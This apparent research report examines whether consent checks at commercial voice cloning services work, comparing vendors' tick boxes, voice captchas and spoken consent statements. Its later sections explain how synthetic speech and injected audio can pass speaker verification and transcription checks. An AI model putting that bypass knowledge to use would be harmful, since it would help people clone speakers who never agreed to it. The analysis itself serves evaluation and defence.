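# Do consent safeguards at commercial voice cloning services work?

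## What is voice cloning, and what would a consent check have to establish?

Voice cloning uses recordings of a real person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. Commercial services sell it by subscription. A customer uploads a sample, types some text, and gets back audio of that voice reading it. Most of these companies require the consent of the person whose voice is cloned, and many have built checks into their products to enforce this rule. Judging those checks requires knowing how little cloning needs from the speaker, what consent consists of, and what a check is supposed to achieve.

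### How a sample becomes a clone

Researchers have used the term "voice cloning" loosely, disagreeing mostly about how much audio a method can use and still count as cloning. In *Voice Cloning*, Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) proposed a standard definition: replicating a specific person's voice with a text-to-speech system.

Such a system usually works in stages. A text-analysis module expands numbers and abbreviations and works out how to pronounce each word. An acoustic model turns the result into a description of the sound, often a spectrogram (a map of the energy at each frequency over time). A vocoder converts that description into a waveform. None of these stages is specific to any person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) explains that cloning adds a speaker embedding, a list of numbers computed from the sample that steers the output towards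 one voice. Some newer models take the sample itself as a prompt and generate new speech to match it.

Voice cloning systems often compute these embeddings with networks taken from speaker verification, the software that estimates whether two recordings come from the same person.

Once the clone exists, its user can make it say anything by typing the text. A speaker who agrees to be cloned is therefore agreeing before anyone has written what the clone will say.

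### Instant and fine-tuned cloning

Vendors offer two methods of voice cloning. Instant cloning uses a short sample to steer an unchanged model as it generates speech, while fine-tuned cloning adjusts the model's parameters on a longer set of recordings. ElevenLabs, a leading vendor of synthetic speech, makes the same distinction between its "Instant" and "Professional" products in its *Voice cloning* explainer. The explainer says professional cloning takes "minutes", but the company's *Voice cloning* product guide, as of November 2026, lists three to six hours and notes that a queue can extend this to 24. The guide's figure is the better one to use because it matches Limebear's comparison on the company's own site, *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*.

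A smaller vendor, PatientDesk AI, is more informative about measured quality. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Turkish system and scores its clones by cosine similarity. The score is $\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert}$, where $a$ is the embedding of the clone's speech and $b$ is the embedding of a real recording that the system has not used. It reaches 1 when the two embeddings point the same way. For comparison, a different person's voice scored 0.20 in a live test of the company's speaker check.

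| Method | Audio | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, instant | 1–2 minutes recommended, 10 seconds minimum | Almost none | "Convincing likeness" (vendor's description) |
| ElevenLabs, professional | 30–180 minutes | Usually 3–6 hours | "Virtually indistinguishable" (vendor's description) |
| Alania-2, instant | 20–30 seconds recommended, 3 seconds minimum | Almost none | Similarity about 0.65 |
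| Alania-2, professional | 1–5 minutes | 3–4.5 minutes | Similarity about 0.77 |

Fine-tuning gives a closer match at both companies. Only one product requires the half hour of audio and the afternoon's wait, and fine-tuning can be much lighter. Alania-2 trains a small add-on to the model in about two minutes. The commercial model in *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) adjusts even less, a single vector per speaker, so one service can hold thousands of fine-tuned voices.

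An instant clone also doesn't keep improving with more audio. ElevenLabs sees little gain beyond two or three minutes. Alania-2 breaks down past 30 seconds, and with a 60-second sample, a speech recogniser gets nearly half the characters wrong. This matters for consent because a recording as short as a voicemail greeting can be enough to clone a voice.

An imperfect likeness is often good enough to fool people. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and its original for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised that a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems. Players caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, where guessing would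 catch half. The players knew to look for fakes, but someone answering a call from a familiar voice has no such warning, so the real-world detection rate is probably lower.

### The person at risk may never touch the product

Four parties have a stake in a clone: the user, who holds the account and asks for the clone; the speaker, whose voice is cloned; the vendor, which runs the service; and the listener, who hears the result. A consent check is useful when the user and the speaker are different people, since consent is hardly a problem when, for example, an author clones their own voice to narrate their own book.

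In that case the vendor deals only with the user. The speaker has no account, has never seen the terms of service, and may not know that the clone exists. For example, *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) cloned the voices of dozens of professional voice actors to study how well software can trace a clone to its source. The paper acknowledges that the actors had not consented and does not treat a lack of objection as consent. The researchers never released the clones, but a user with worse intentions would have needed nothing more from the actors to make them.

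Voice cloning can also harm people who are neither the speaker nor the user. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, studied 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 and sorted the people affected by whether they were the subject of synthetic speech, interacted with it, suffered because of it, or were excluded by it. In "swatting", a caller uses a synthetic voice to report a false emergency and send armed police to a school or home. The people inside may be hurt even though they never hear the voice. A consent check could work perfectly and still not prevent this harm, because the caller may be using a clone of their own voice or a voice that belongs to nobody.

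A less obvious harm is that listeners have become more likely to call a real voice fake. Müller and Choong found that accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% in a 2021 version of their game to 64.1% in the 2026 version.

### One capability, good and bad uses

Limebear lists the ordinary commercial uses: audiobooks, dubbing an advertisement into several languages, dialogue for video games, and replacing a misspoken line in a podcast without re-recording the episode. Voice cloning also has a medical use. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control muscles, can take away a person's speech. Leibowitz's *Living with Lemons, Speaking in Her Own Voice* describes how ElevenLabs rebuilt the voice of a woman with ALS from a video diary she had recorded before her speech changed. The Scott-Morgan Foundation's *ElevenLabs Voice Cloning FAQs* suggest that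 people in this position ask relatives for old voicemails.

The ALS patient's family and an impostor can follow the same technical steps: gather old recordings of a voice, upload them, and generate new speech in that voice. Because voice cloning is dual-use in this way, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, a developer cannot easily train away the harmful use and keep the legitimate one.

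A vendor can control who uses its model and how. A deployment-time safeguard is a control on access to or use of a finished model that doesn't change what the model can do. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) treats deployment as one of three places for safeguards, alongside training and monitoring after release, and describes developers layering all three so that one failure does less damage. A consent check is a clear example of a deployment-time safeguard. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published code for one in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), in which the cloning model starts only after speech-recognition software has matched a spoken consent sentence. The check and the model are separate pieces of software, so the model would clone just as well without the check. It therefore matters a great deal whether the vendor keeps the model on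 its own servers.

### What "the speaker consented" means

The phrase bundles together at least five claims, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

1. The voice belongs to an identified person. Speaker verification, as *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) describes it, compares a new clip with a voiceprint that a known person enrolled earlier. A cloning service meeting a new user has no such voiceprint on file. It can compare two recordings that the user supplies, and a match suggests that both contain the same voice, but it leaves open whose voice that is. Attaching a name takes something from outside the audio, such as an identity document.

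2. That person took part. Old recordings cannot establish this, however clear they are. Even a live reading has limits. ElevenLabs concedes in its explainer that verification cannot guarantee that an uploaded recording belongs to the requester, "only that the requester was present and actively participating".

3. The person understood and agreed. Reading a sentence aloud shows that someone read a sentence aloud. Hugging Face recommends that the sentence name the model, as part of making consent explicit and informed, though a model's name tells most people very little about what it can do. Signatures have the same weakness. Hutiri and colleagues report voice actors who had signed contracts allowing unlimited AI use of their voices and later said "I did not realise" or "I had no choice".

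4. The agreement covers this use. Some of those contracts dated from 2005 and 2016, long before current voice models. The researchers behind *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), who made cloned speech from existing recordings, state that a dataset or copyright licence is not in itself consent to cloning, and they restricted their audio to approved research. Scope is especially awkward for a check at sign-up, since it comes before the user has typed a word. A speaker might happily agree to narrate a novel and refuse to endorse a diet pill.

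5. The speaker can withdraw. No test at the moment of cloning can show this, because it depends on how the service behaves afterwards. Deleting a clone stops new audio. It does nothing about files that the user has already downloaded and passed on.

As of November 2026, ElevenLabs lets users make professional clones only of their own voice, even if another person has consented to being cloned. A speaker who wants to lend a voice must create the clone in their own account and share a private link, and nobody can export the clone as a file. ElevenLabs then has to establish only whether the user is the speaker. If that check is reliable, the speaker's agreement mostly follows from their making the clone, and they keep control of it. Instant cloning has no such rule. Limebear describes a user confirming that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice, and Saygili and colleagues admit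 that for Alania-2's instant clones "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse".

### Speakers who do not fit the check

A dead speaker cannot take part in a consent check or withdraw consent given earlier. Hutiri and colleagues treat making the dead speak as a violation of their right to decide about their own identity, and add that it can distress relatives. In one of their cases, a social media channel gave murdered children synthetic voices to narrate their own deaths. The situation is different if the person made a clone while alive, as many people with ALS do, and the original agreement said what should happen to the voice after death. An heir's permission is not the speaker's own consent, and a vendor that accepted it would need proof of the relationship.

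A matching voice is not normally enough to establish consent when the speaker is a minor. A ten-year-old can read a prompt aloud and match their own recordings, so a voice check would pass. But the decision should normally involve a parent or guardian, whose voice will not match. Establishing consent therefore requires both people and some evidence of how they are related.

Some people cannot read a script aloud because of illness, disability or the language of the prompt. The Scott-Morgan Foundation urges people with ALS to make a professional clone early, since they will need their natural voice to pass verification. For those who are too late, TalkLink's *How to make an ElevenLabs professional voice clone* (May 2026), a New Zealand guide, describes a manual route in which the applicant uploads identification, medical evidence and a signed consent form. Some such exception seems unavoidable,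 because requiring a live reading would exclude the people with perhaps the strongest claim to the technology. But the vendor then has to guard a second route, which relies on different evidence and can be cheated in other ways.

### Four things "work" could mean

The lowest standard for a consent check is stopping a casual user, such as a prankster who wants to clone a colleague's voice and gives up at the first obstacle. Testers can measure this by making simple attempts without preparation and counting how many are refused.

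It is much harder to stop a determined user, who prepares and tries repeatedly. The International AI Safety Report's update found that sophisticated attackers got past AI safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure does not come from voice cloning, but the same arithmetic applies. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to one half for ten attempts gives a $p$ of about 0.067. So a check that blocks 93% of single attempts would fail about half the time against an attacker who tries ten times, unless the vendor limits retries.

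A third standard is reducing total harm, and a single company's refusal rate can be a misleading measure of that. If blocked users move to another service or to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the vendor's record improves but the victims are no better off. But a check that lets some misuse through might still prevent a good deal of harm if most misuse is impulsive. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, notes that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

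The last standard is that misuse can be traced, which a safeguard can meet without preventing any misuse. PatientDesk AI stores each user's statement of consent with the cloned voice, so a user who lies can still clone the voice, but the false statement stays on record. ElevenLabs claims in its November 2026 guide that it can instantly trace all audio from its models to the user responsible. Such a trace leads to an account, and it identifies a person only if the vendor knows who is behind that account. It also comes after the speaker has been harmed.

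## Which consent checks do vendors use?

Vendors' consent checks range from a box the user ticks to a contract the speaker signs. Between these, some services have someone read a script into a microphone, and the stricter ones compare that reading with the recordings to be cloned. A company can use a weaker check on its cheap product than on its expensive one, so rating a vendor as a whole makes little sense.

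### Ticking a box

Self-attestation means that the user ticks a box or types a statement claiming the right to clone the voice. As of November 2026, ElevenLabs' guide *Instant Voice Cloning* listed only four steps, none of which required the speaker to take part: uploading or recording the audio, naming the voice, confirming that the user has "the right and consent" to clone it, and clicking to save.

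In 2024 the usual consent check was a tick box. Proof News, an investigative outlet, tried eight tools for *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* (June 2024) and found tick boxes at ElevenLabs, PlayHT and LOVO. LOVO's terms required written consent from every identifiable person whose voice a user cloned, but its product, Genny, only required users to tick a box. Genny also had a form for the voice owner's contact details, which users could leave blank.

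Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of six companies lacked basic protections against unauthorised cloning. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* names the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and LOVO, which all relied on users ticking a box as their consent check. The other two were Descript and Resemble AI.

The consent box may belong to a different company from the one that makes the clone. HighLevel, which sells marketing software, lets its customers give a cloned voice to an automated telephone agent. In HighLevel's *Create and Use Voice AI Voice Cloning* (2026), the user chooses ElevenLabs or Cartesia to supply the clone, then ticks a rights and consent box on HighLevel's own form. ElevenLabs' developer interface for instant clones has fields for the audio, a name and some optional settings, but none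 for consent. The company running the model is then relying on a promise that the user made to HighLevel. Smallest.ai's *Create a Voice Clone* describes a similarly short process, in which a developer sends one audio file and a display name in a single request.

Until September 2026, Speechify's developer interface asked for the speaker's full name and email address. The customer supplied both, so this was still self-attestation, like ticking a box. In a July 2026 complaint, the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, argued that Speechify's self-certification gave no meaningful protection against unauthorised cloning, and objected that people could open accounts under false identities. The second objection is more damaging, because a false name makes even the record of self-attestation unreliable.

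### Reading a script aloud

When Proof News tested Descript and Veed, two services for editing recordings and video, in June 2024, both required the user to read a supplied script into the microphone. Transcription software then checked the words, so a user could not clone a stranger's voice simply by uploading clips found online.

This kind of check doesn't need to compare voices if the service builds the clone from the reading itself, as in the design that Hugging Face published. For each session, a language model writes two new sentences, one giving consent and one adding a wider variety of speech sounds. The recording of both sentences serves as the evidence of consent and as the sample, so the system clones the voice that gave consent. Using new sentences each time also prevents a user from submitting an old consent recording.

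Transcribing a spoken consent statement doesn't show whether a person or a loudspeaker produced the words. Proof News used synthetic speech to get past the consent checks at Descript and Veed.

### The voice captcha

ElevenLabs puts a stricter check, a voice captcha, on its professional clones. According to its undated guide to its voices, the user uploads training samples and then has ten seconds to read a displayed line of text aloud. Software compares this reading with the samples. If the voices match, the clone goes on to fine-tuning; otherwise, the user has four more attempts.

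The captcha guards against a user who already has plenty of recordings of someone else, because those recordings are unlikely to contain the words of the prompt and ten seconds is not long to find a substitute. It appears to check the words as well as the voice. In early November 2026, ElevenLabs' changelog listed a fix so that the captcha would accept Serbian readings in Latin or mixed script, and the alphabet would not matter if the captcha tested only the voice.

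Honest users can fail verification for mundane reasons. As of November 2026, ElevenLabs' product guide *Professional Voice Cloning* recommends verifying in a similar tone to the samples and with the same or similar equipment. A speaker who recorded in a studio and verifies on a laptop could therefore have trouble.

ElevenLabs has become more lenient with users who repeatedly fail verification. Under the older guide, these users had to go to the help centre for a manual check. According to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone*, they can now wait 24 hours and try again, or ask support to clear the failed attempts. This is reasonable for someone with a bad microphone, but it makes the cap on attempts a daily one. If the allowance is still five, the ten attempts that gave an attacker even odds in the earlier illustration would take two days.

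ElevenLabs' professional guide presents verification as confirming that the voice belongs to the user. But in its *Voice cloning* explainer, quoted earlier, the company admits that a pass shows only that the requester took part. It also places responsibility for authorised use with the person who makes the clone. The company's strictest automated check therefore still relies on the user's promise.

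### A spoken consent statement

A consent statement is a set text that the speaker reads aloud to agree to the cloning, whereas a captcha can use any text. The vendor can compare the voice in the recorded statement with the sample, and keep the recording as evidence.

OpenAI uses this method for custom voices made from recordings. As of late 2026, the speaker had to read one of the company's fixed phrases, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. The check fails if the speaker departs from the script. The customer also uploads a separate sample of up to 60 seconds, which OpenAI rejects if it is from a different speaker. One consent recording can support several voices, so an actor can try different samples.

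Murf, another speech vendor, has a similar procedure. As of November 2026, Murf's *Create Voice Clone* requires the speaker to declare that the voice is their own and agree to an AI clone of it. The job fails if the words or the speaker don't match. Murf can waive the whole check for a customer's workspace, but its instructions don't give conditions for doing so.

Google and Microsoft also ask for spoken statements. As of 2025, Google's instant custom voice took a recorded consent statement and a short sample, and returned a "voice cloning key" that the customer's software sends with each request for speech in that voice. Google extended key generation to its EU and US regions on 21 October 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TTS release notes*. Microsoft's Azure service asked for a more specific statement in 2025, in which the speaker had to give their own name and the name of the company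 that would use the voice. This applied to custom voice, which is fine-tuned, and to personal voice, which works from a short sample.

It is unclear whether a consent statement works better than a captcha. The statement requires the speaker to express agreement, which a captcha may not. But the statement's wording is fixed, so a recording of it can be reused long after the speaker made it.

Speechify's new check combines the advantages of both. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* sets out the procedure for developers:

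1. The customer gives the speaker's full name and requests a phrase. The phrase works once, expires quickly, and is valid only in that customer's workspace.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud exactly as it appears.
3. The customer sends the recording together with the sample to be cloned.
4. Speechify transcribes the recording, checks the words against the phrase, and checks that the speaker is the person in the sample. It then keeps the recording as the consent record.

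A misread phrase, a different speaker and an unusable recording each produce a different error. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* adds that permission relayed by someone else does not pass. An assistant with an author's genuine signed release would still need the author to make the recording.

Speechify switched off the old name-and-email route on 23 September 2026, for every customer and every version of the interface. It normally gives 12 months' notice of such changes, but explained the hurry by writing that "cloning a voice without checking the speaker agreed is a safety liability". The Consumer Federation had made a similar argument two months earlier, although Speechify did not mention the complaint in its notice.

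The change leaves gaps. Clones that customers made under the old rules still work, and their consent record is a typed name and email address. The customer also supplies the name that goes with the new phrase, and the documented procedure doesn't check that name against an identity document. The new rule covers the developer interface, so it doesn't establish which consent checks Speechify's consumer products use.

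### Approval by a person

Respeecher, which sells voice cloning to film and game studios, did not offer self-service cloning when Proof News looked in June 2024. Customers filled in a contact form explaining whose voice they wanted and why. Respeecher then required explicit permission through a mutually signed agreement. It warned that a clone needed extra security checks and developer work, and might be expensive.

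A signed agreement can cover details that a ten-second recording can't, such as which uses the speaker allows and for how long. Staff can also notice when a request makes no sense. A signed agreement with staff review is probably the strongest of these checks, but it depends on how carefully staff look, which outsiders can't easily find out.

ElevenLabs uses human review in two narrower cases. The first is manual verification for people who have lost their natural speech, which developers can request as described in ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification*. The second is the Voice Library, a marketplace where speakers can share their clones and earn rewards when others use them. According to ElevenLabs' *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?*, the library accepts only professional clones "verified by a human".

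Some vendors have also required customers to get approval before using voice cloning. OpenAI offers recorded custom voices only to eligible customers, who have to go through its sales team, and it limits each organisation to 20 of them. Microsoft also made customers apply for access. Approving customers lets the vendor know who is using the product and probably deters most impostors. It doesn't establish that any particular speaker agreed, so both companies still ask for the spoken statement.

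OpenAI has a second product, without these requirements, that lets any customer of its developer platform generate a voice from a written description. No consent recording is needed because there is no speaker to record. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person.

### Does ElevenLabs verify instant clones?

ElevenLabs has published conflicting accounts of its consent checks for instant cloning. It states in its explainer that both instant and professional cloning include voice captcha verification. It also promises captcha protection on its marketing page *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, where it tells customers that "Only you can authorize your clone". But according to its instant cloning guide, which was online at the same time in November 2026, users only have to confirm their rights.

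ElevenLabs' developer documentation indicates that not every instant clone has to pass a captcha. According to *Create IVC voice*, after a developer submits samples for an instant clone, the system returns a yes-or-no value for whether the new voice requires verification. That value would be unnecessary if every instant clone had to pass a captcha. *Get PVC verification captcha*, which documents how to fetch a captcha, covers only professional clones.

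ElevenLabs requires verification in some cases, such as when the samples match a "protected voice" that is available in its Voice Library. The user must then either verify the new clone before using it or switch to the library's version. ElevenLabs blocks some matching clones outright. So the explainer is right that instant cloning has a verification step, but wrong to imply that everyone goes through it, since a user making an ordinary instant clone only has to tick a box.

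It is less certain when ElevenLabs began requiring verification for some flagged voices. In June 2024, Proof News found only the tick box on the $5 plan, and a company spokesperson pointed to the captcha on the professional version. Consumer Reports found the same in March 2025. The earliest firm evidence of the verification is from 29 January 2026, when Sync, a lip-sync service that gets its speech from ElevenLabs, updated its help page *Why am I getting "The voice may violate ElevenLabs Terms of Service" error*. The page covers an error that appears when a voice may break ElevenLabs' terms and "requires verification".

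By June 2026, ElevenLabs' developer documentation included the yes-or-no value but did not mention protected voices. The release of 9 November 2026 added those details. The matching may be older, since that release only announced that the system would tell developers which library voice their samples had matched.

Sync lists famous people and restricted or copyrighted material as reasons for a flag, and ElevenLabs separately keeps a blocklist of public figures. ElevenLabs doesn't define "protected" in its developer documentation, so it is unclear how many people the rule covers. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, told Proof News in 2024 that every uploaded file should have to pass a check that the voice's owner had authorised the upload. Matching against protected voices does something like this for people whose voices ElevenLabs has on file. It can't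 protect a private person whose voice isn't on file, so under the documented rules the tick box is the only safeguard against an impostor who clones that person's voice from a voicemail greeting.

### Why the cheaper products have weaker checks

As of November 2026, instant cloning at ElevenLabs required at least the $6-a-month Starter plan, according to the software developer Fora Soft (2026). Professional cloning, which includes a captcha, required the more expensive Creator plan. Respeecher, which requires signed agreements, and OpenAI, which requires sales approval, are harder for a casual customer to use.

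In its guide to voices, ElevenLabs justifies the captcha for professional clones by their high quality, and lists as a safeguard for instant clones that they won't sound identical to the original. But an imperfect clone can still do harm. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study usually mistook clones for the original speaker, and a relative on a bad telephone line won't be comparing audio quality. Impostors also have more use for the cheaper instant clones, because they need far less audio.

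Convenience is probably a better explanation. A professional customer has already gathered long recordings and expects to wait, so a ten-second reading adds almost no work. For an instant clone, the same reading is a large part of the job, and some customers who have permission will not have the speaker with them. A vendor that requires the reading risks losing them to a competitor that only asks them to tick a box.

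The vendor may also have more money at stake in the expensive product. ElevenLabs pays rewards for professional clones in its Voice Library and lets other customers use them commercially. If a clone turned out to be of someone other than the person who uploaded it, the company would have been selling a stolen voice. It doesn't let customers share instant clones, so it has less reason to find out whose voices they are. Protected-voice matching fits this pattern, since it steers customers towards the copy for which the voice's owner is paid.

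Human review is expensive, and nobody could offer Respeecher's procedure for $6 a month, but that doesn't explain why some services have no automated checks. Speechify now requires its spoken phrase on every plan that includes cloning, starting with the cheapest paid one, and Murf requires a spoken statement for clones that involve no fine-tuning, so a fast product can have a voice-matching check. Murf's waivers suggest that business customers can sometimes get a looser check than everyone else.

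Some vendors restrict cloning to paid accounts, which can serve as a check. In early 2023, people used ElevenLabs to make celebrities and politicians appear to say vile or alarming things. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities say awful things* reports that the company blamed "free anonymous accounts" and moved cloning to paid plans as a form of identity verification. Speechify's interface also blocks cloning on free accounts. A payment card gives the vendor some idea of who the user is but no information about the person whose voice is being cloned.

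### Current practice by vendor

The rows below for PlayHT, LOVO, Descript, Veed, Resemble AI and Respeecher describe what testers found on the dates given, and any of these companies may have changed its procedure since. Meta bought PlayAI, the company behind PlayHT, in July 2025. Coqui, the company behind VoCloner, appeared to be shutting down when Proof News tested it in June 2024.

| Vendor | Product | Check | Who may use it | Date of evidence |
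|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOVO | Genny | Tick box, with optional contact details for the speaker | Anyone, including free accounts | June 2024 and March 2025 |
| PlayHT | Voice cloning | Tick box | Anyone, including free accounts | June 2024 and March 2025 |
| HighLevel | Voice AI, with clones from ElevenLabs or Cartesia | Tick box | HighLevel customers | 2026 |
| Smallest.ai | Instant clone, developer interface | One audio file, with no separate consent recording | Developers with an account | 2026 |
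| ElevenLabs | Instant cloning | Tick box, plus verification for flagged voices | Starter plan and above | November 2026 |
| Descript | Voice cloning | Script read aloud, checked by transcription | Anyone, including free accounts | June 2024 |
| Veed | Voice cloning | Script read aloud, checked by transcription | Anyone, including free accounts | June 2024 |
| Resemble AI | Voice cloning | More than a tick box, by Consumer Reports' assessment | The public | March 2025 |
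| ElevenLabs | Professional cloning | Voice captcha compared with the samples | Creator plan and above, own voice only | November 2026 |
| Murf | Voice clone, developer interface | Fixed consent statement compared with the sample, unless waived | Developers with an account | November 2026 |
| Google | Instant custom voice | Spoken consent statement | Approved customers | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Azure custom voice and personal voice | Consent statement naming the speaker and the company | Approved customers | 2025 |
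| OpenAI | Custom voices from recordings | Fixed consent statement compared with the sample | Eligible customers, through sales | Late 2026 |
| Speechify | Voice cloning, developer interface | Single-use phrase compared with the sample | Paid plans | September 2026 |
| Respeecher | Custom voice | Signed agreement and review by staff | Customers who apply | June 2024 |

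## What can a recorded statement of consent prove?

Apart from signed contracts, the strictest checks that vendors use all depend on a recording of somebody reading a line of text. Software can check the words in the recording, compare the voice with the sample, and look for signs that a person is speaking live.

### Words, voice and presence

A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a program compares the transcript with the prompt. A match shows only that the audio contains the right words.

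Speaker verification compares the voice in the reading with the voice in the sample. A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, and the system accepts the pair if their cosine similarity, the score used earlier for Alania-2's clones, reaches a threshold $\tau$. The network is trained to give recordings of the same person similar embeddings whatever the words are, so a vendor can compare a ten-second prompt with a podcast. A pass means that the two recordings are similar by this particular network's measure.

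A liveness check tests whether the audio comes from a person speaking now, so it has to catch both old recordings of the real speaker and synthetic speech. An unpredictable prompt is a crude check against recordings, because the speaker has probably never said that sentence before. It doesn't stop a synthesiser, which can read any sentence. Catching synthetic speech requires spoof detection, software trained to tell synthetic or altered speech from genuine speech. A spoof detector may let an old recording through, because the voice on it is human.

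The audio may also never have passed through a microphone. In an injection attack, someone feeds a file straight into the system in place of live capture. The US standards agency NIST added requirements for detecting such attacks to the latest revision of its Digital Identity Guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* (July 2026). Those guidelines cover online identity checks in general, but a web page that records a consent statement is vulnerable to the same attack.

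### Choosing a threshold

A speaker verifier can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets an impostor through, and a false rejection turns away the genuine speaker. Both rates depend on the threshold:

$$\text{FAR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{impostor attempts scoring at least } \tau}{\text{all impostor attempts}}, \qquad \text{FRR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{genuine attempts scoring below } \tau}{\text{all genuine attempts}}$$

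Raising $\tau$ lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. A lower EER means the system separates the two groups better. The survey *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) found that researchers used the EER more than any other measure.

PatientDesk AI has published figures for its own consent check, which is unusual. For Alania-2's professional clones, the speaker reads a random Turkish sentence, and Saygili and colleagues set the threshold at 0.45. They report that this rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of impostor pairs, so the company is operating close to the equal error rate. The test was small, with 13 speakers supplying 2,460 different-speaker pairs but only 84 same-speaker pairs. The false acceptance rate amounts to about 11 pairs. One rejection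 among 84 pairs would be 1.2%, so the 0.5% can't be a simple count and may come from smoothing.

A low EER doesn't settle where a vendor should put the threshold. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, the results of an international competition to detect fake speech, point out that a real system must fix its threshold in advance and that the two errors are not equally important. They score spoof detectors with a cost instead:

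$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \beta \, P_{\text{miss}}(\tau) + P_{\text{fa}}(\tau), \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{\text{miss}}\,(1-\pi)}{C_{\text{fa}}\,\pi}$$

Here $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of genuine speech that the detector rejects, $P_{\text{fa}}$ is the share of fake speech that it accepts, the $C$ terms are the penalties for each type of error, and $\pi$ is the share of attempts that are fake. The organisers set the penalty for a false acceptance at ten times that for a false rejection and set $\pi$ at 5%, which gives $\beta = 1.9$. $P_{\text{miss}}$ still has more weight in the total than $P_{\text{fa}}$, because the organisers assumed 19 genuine attempts for every fake one.

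If a cloning vendor thought an unauthorised clone was 100 times as bad as an annoyed customer, $\beta$ would fall to 0.19 and the best threshold would be much stricter. The vendor sets the threshold, but while a false rejection may lose it a sale, most of the harm from a false acceptance falls on a speaker who isn't its customer.

### Five tries by a stranger

Consider a check that an unrelated human voice passes 1% of the time, at a service that allows five attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

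$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049$$

or about 4.9%. Five readings by one person are not really independent. A few strangers happen to sound like the speaker and could pass repeatedly, while most never will. Variation of this kind pulls the average chance below 4.9%, so the formula is, if anything, pessimistic about strangers who try their luck.

The 1% figure is far too optimistic for synthetic speech, because it describes people whose voices are unrelated to the speaker's, whereas a cloning system tries to match the speaker. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), which describes the cloning system of a company that makes talking-avatar videos, lists a similarity score from a speaker verification model among the usual tests of instant cloning. Better clones therefore tend to score higher on the kind of scale that a consent check uses.

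Alania-2's clones scored about 0.65 and 0.77 against real recordings of the same people, well above the 0.45 threshold, but Saygili and colleagues don't establish that their consent check uses the same network. PatientDesk AI evidently recognises the problem, because its service won't synthesise a consent sentence that a user has yet to read aloud. This stops users from answering the company's check with its own instant clone, but not with a clone from another synthesiser.

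*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether synthetic speech could pass a speaker verifier. The researchers trained three openly available synthesis systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the verifier's threshold so that only 0.01% of human impostors would pass. Between 43% and 83% of the synthetic clips passed, depending on the synthesis system.

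If five attempts are independent, a stranger with a 0.01% pass rate has a 0.05% chance of passing at least once, while a clone with a 43% pass rate has about a 94% chance. The clone's true chance is probably lower, because five clips from the same clone would tend to pass or fail together, but it is still far higher than the stranger's.

A stricter threshold wouldn't have solved this. The synthetic clips had average similarities of 0.56 to 0.68, and Hong and colleagues say two genuine recordings of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8. The ranges overlap, so a threshold high enough to stop most of the clones would also reject many real speakers.

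The study has limits as evidence about consent checks. Its abstract refers to commercial verifiers, but the researchers tested a network they had trained themselves, so the pass rates don't describe any vendor's product. Twenty minutes is also far more audio than an instant clone needs, and clones made from a short sample might pass less often.

The ASVspoof organisers saw the same pattern on a larger scale. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, their first summary of the competition, report that an ordinary speaker verifier had an EER of 5% against human impostors and much higher error rates against synthetic speech. They also scored it with a combined cost:

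$$1.58\,P_{\text{miss}} + 0.16\,P_{\text{fa, human}} + 0.84\,P_{\text{fa, synthetic}}$$

A system that accepted everybody would score 1 on this measure, where lower is better. The ordinary verifier scored 0.69, only about a third better than no check at all, even with its threshold chosen in hindsight to get the lowest possible score. The best entry, which added spoof detectors to a speaker verifier, scored 0.08.

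### How well does spoof detection work?

The obvious response to that last result is to run a spoof detector alongside the speaker verifier. Detectors can do very well in competitions, but a vendor needs one that works on synthesisers it was not trained on.

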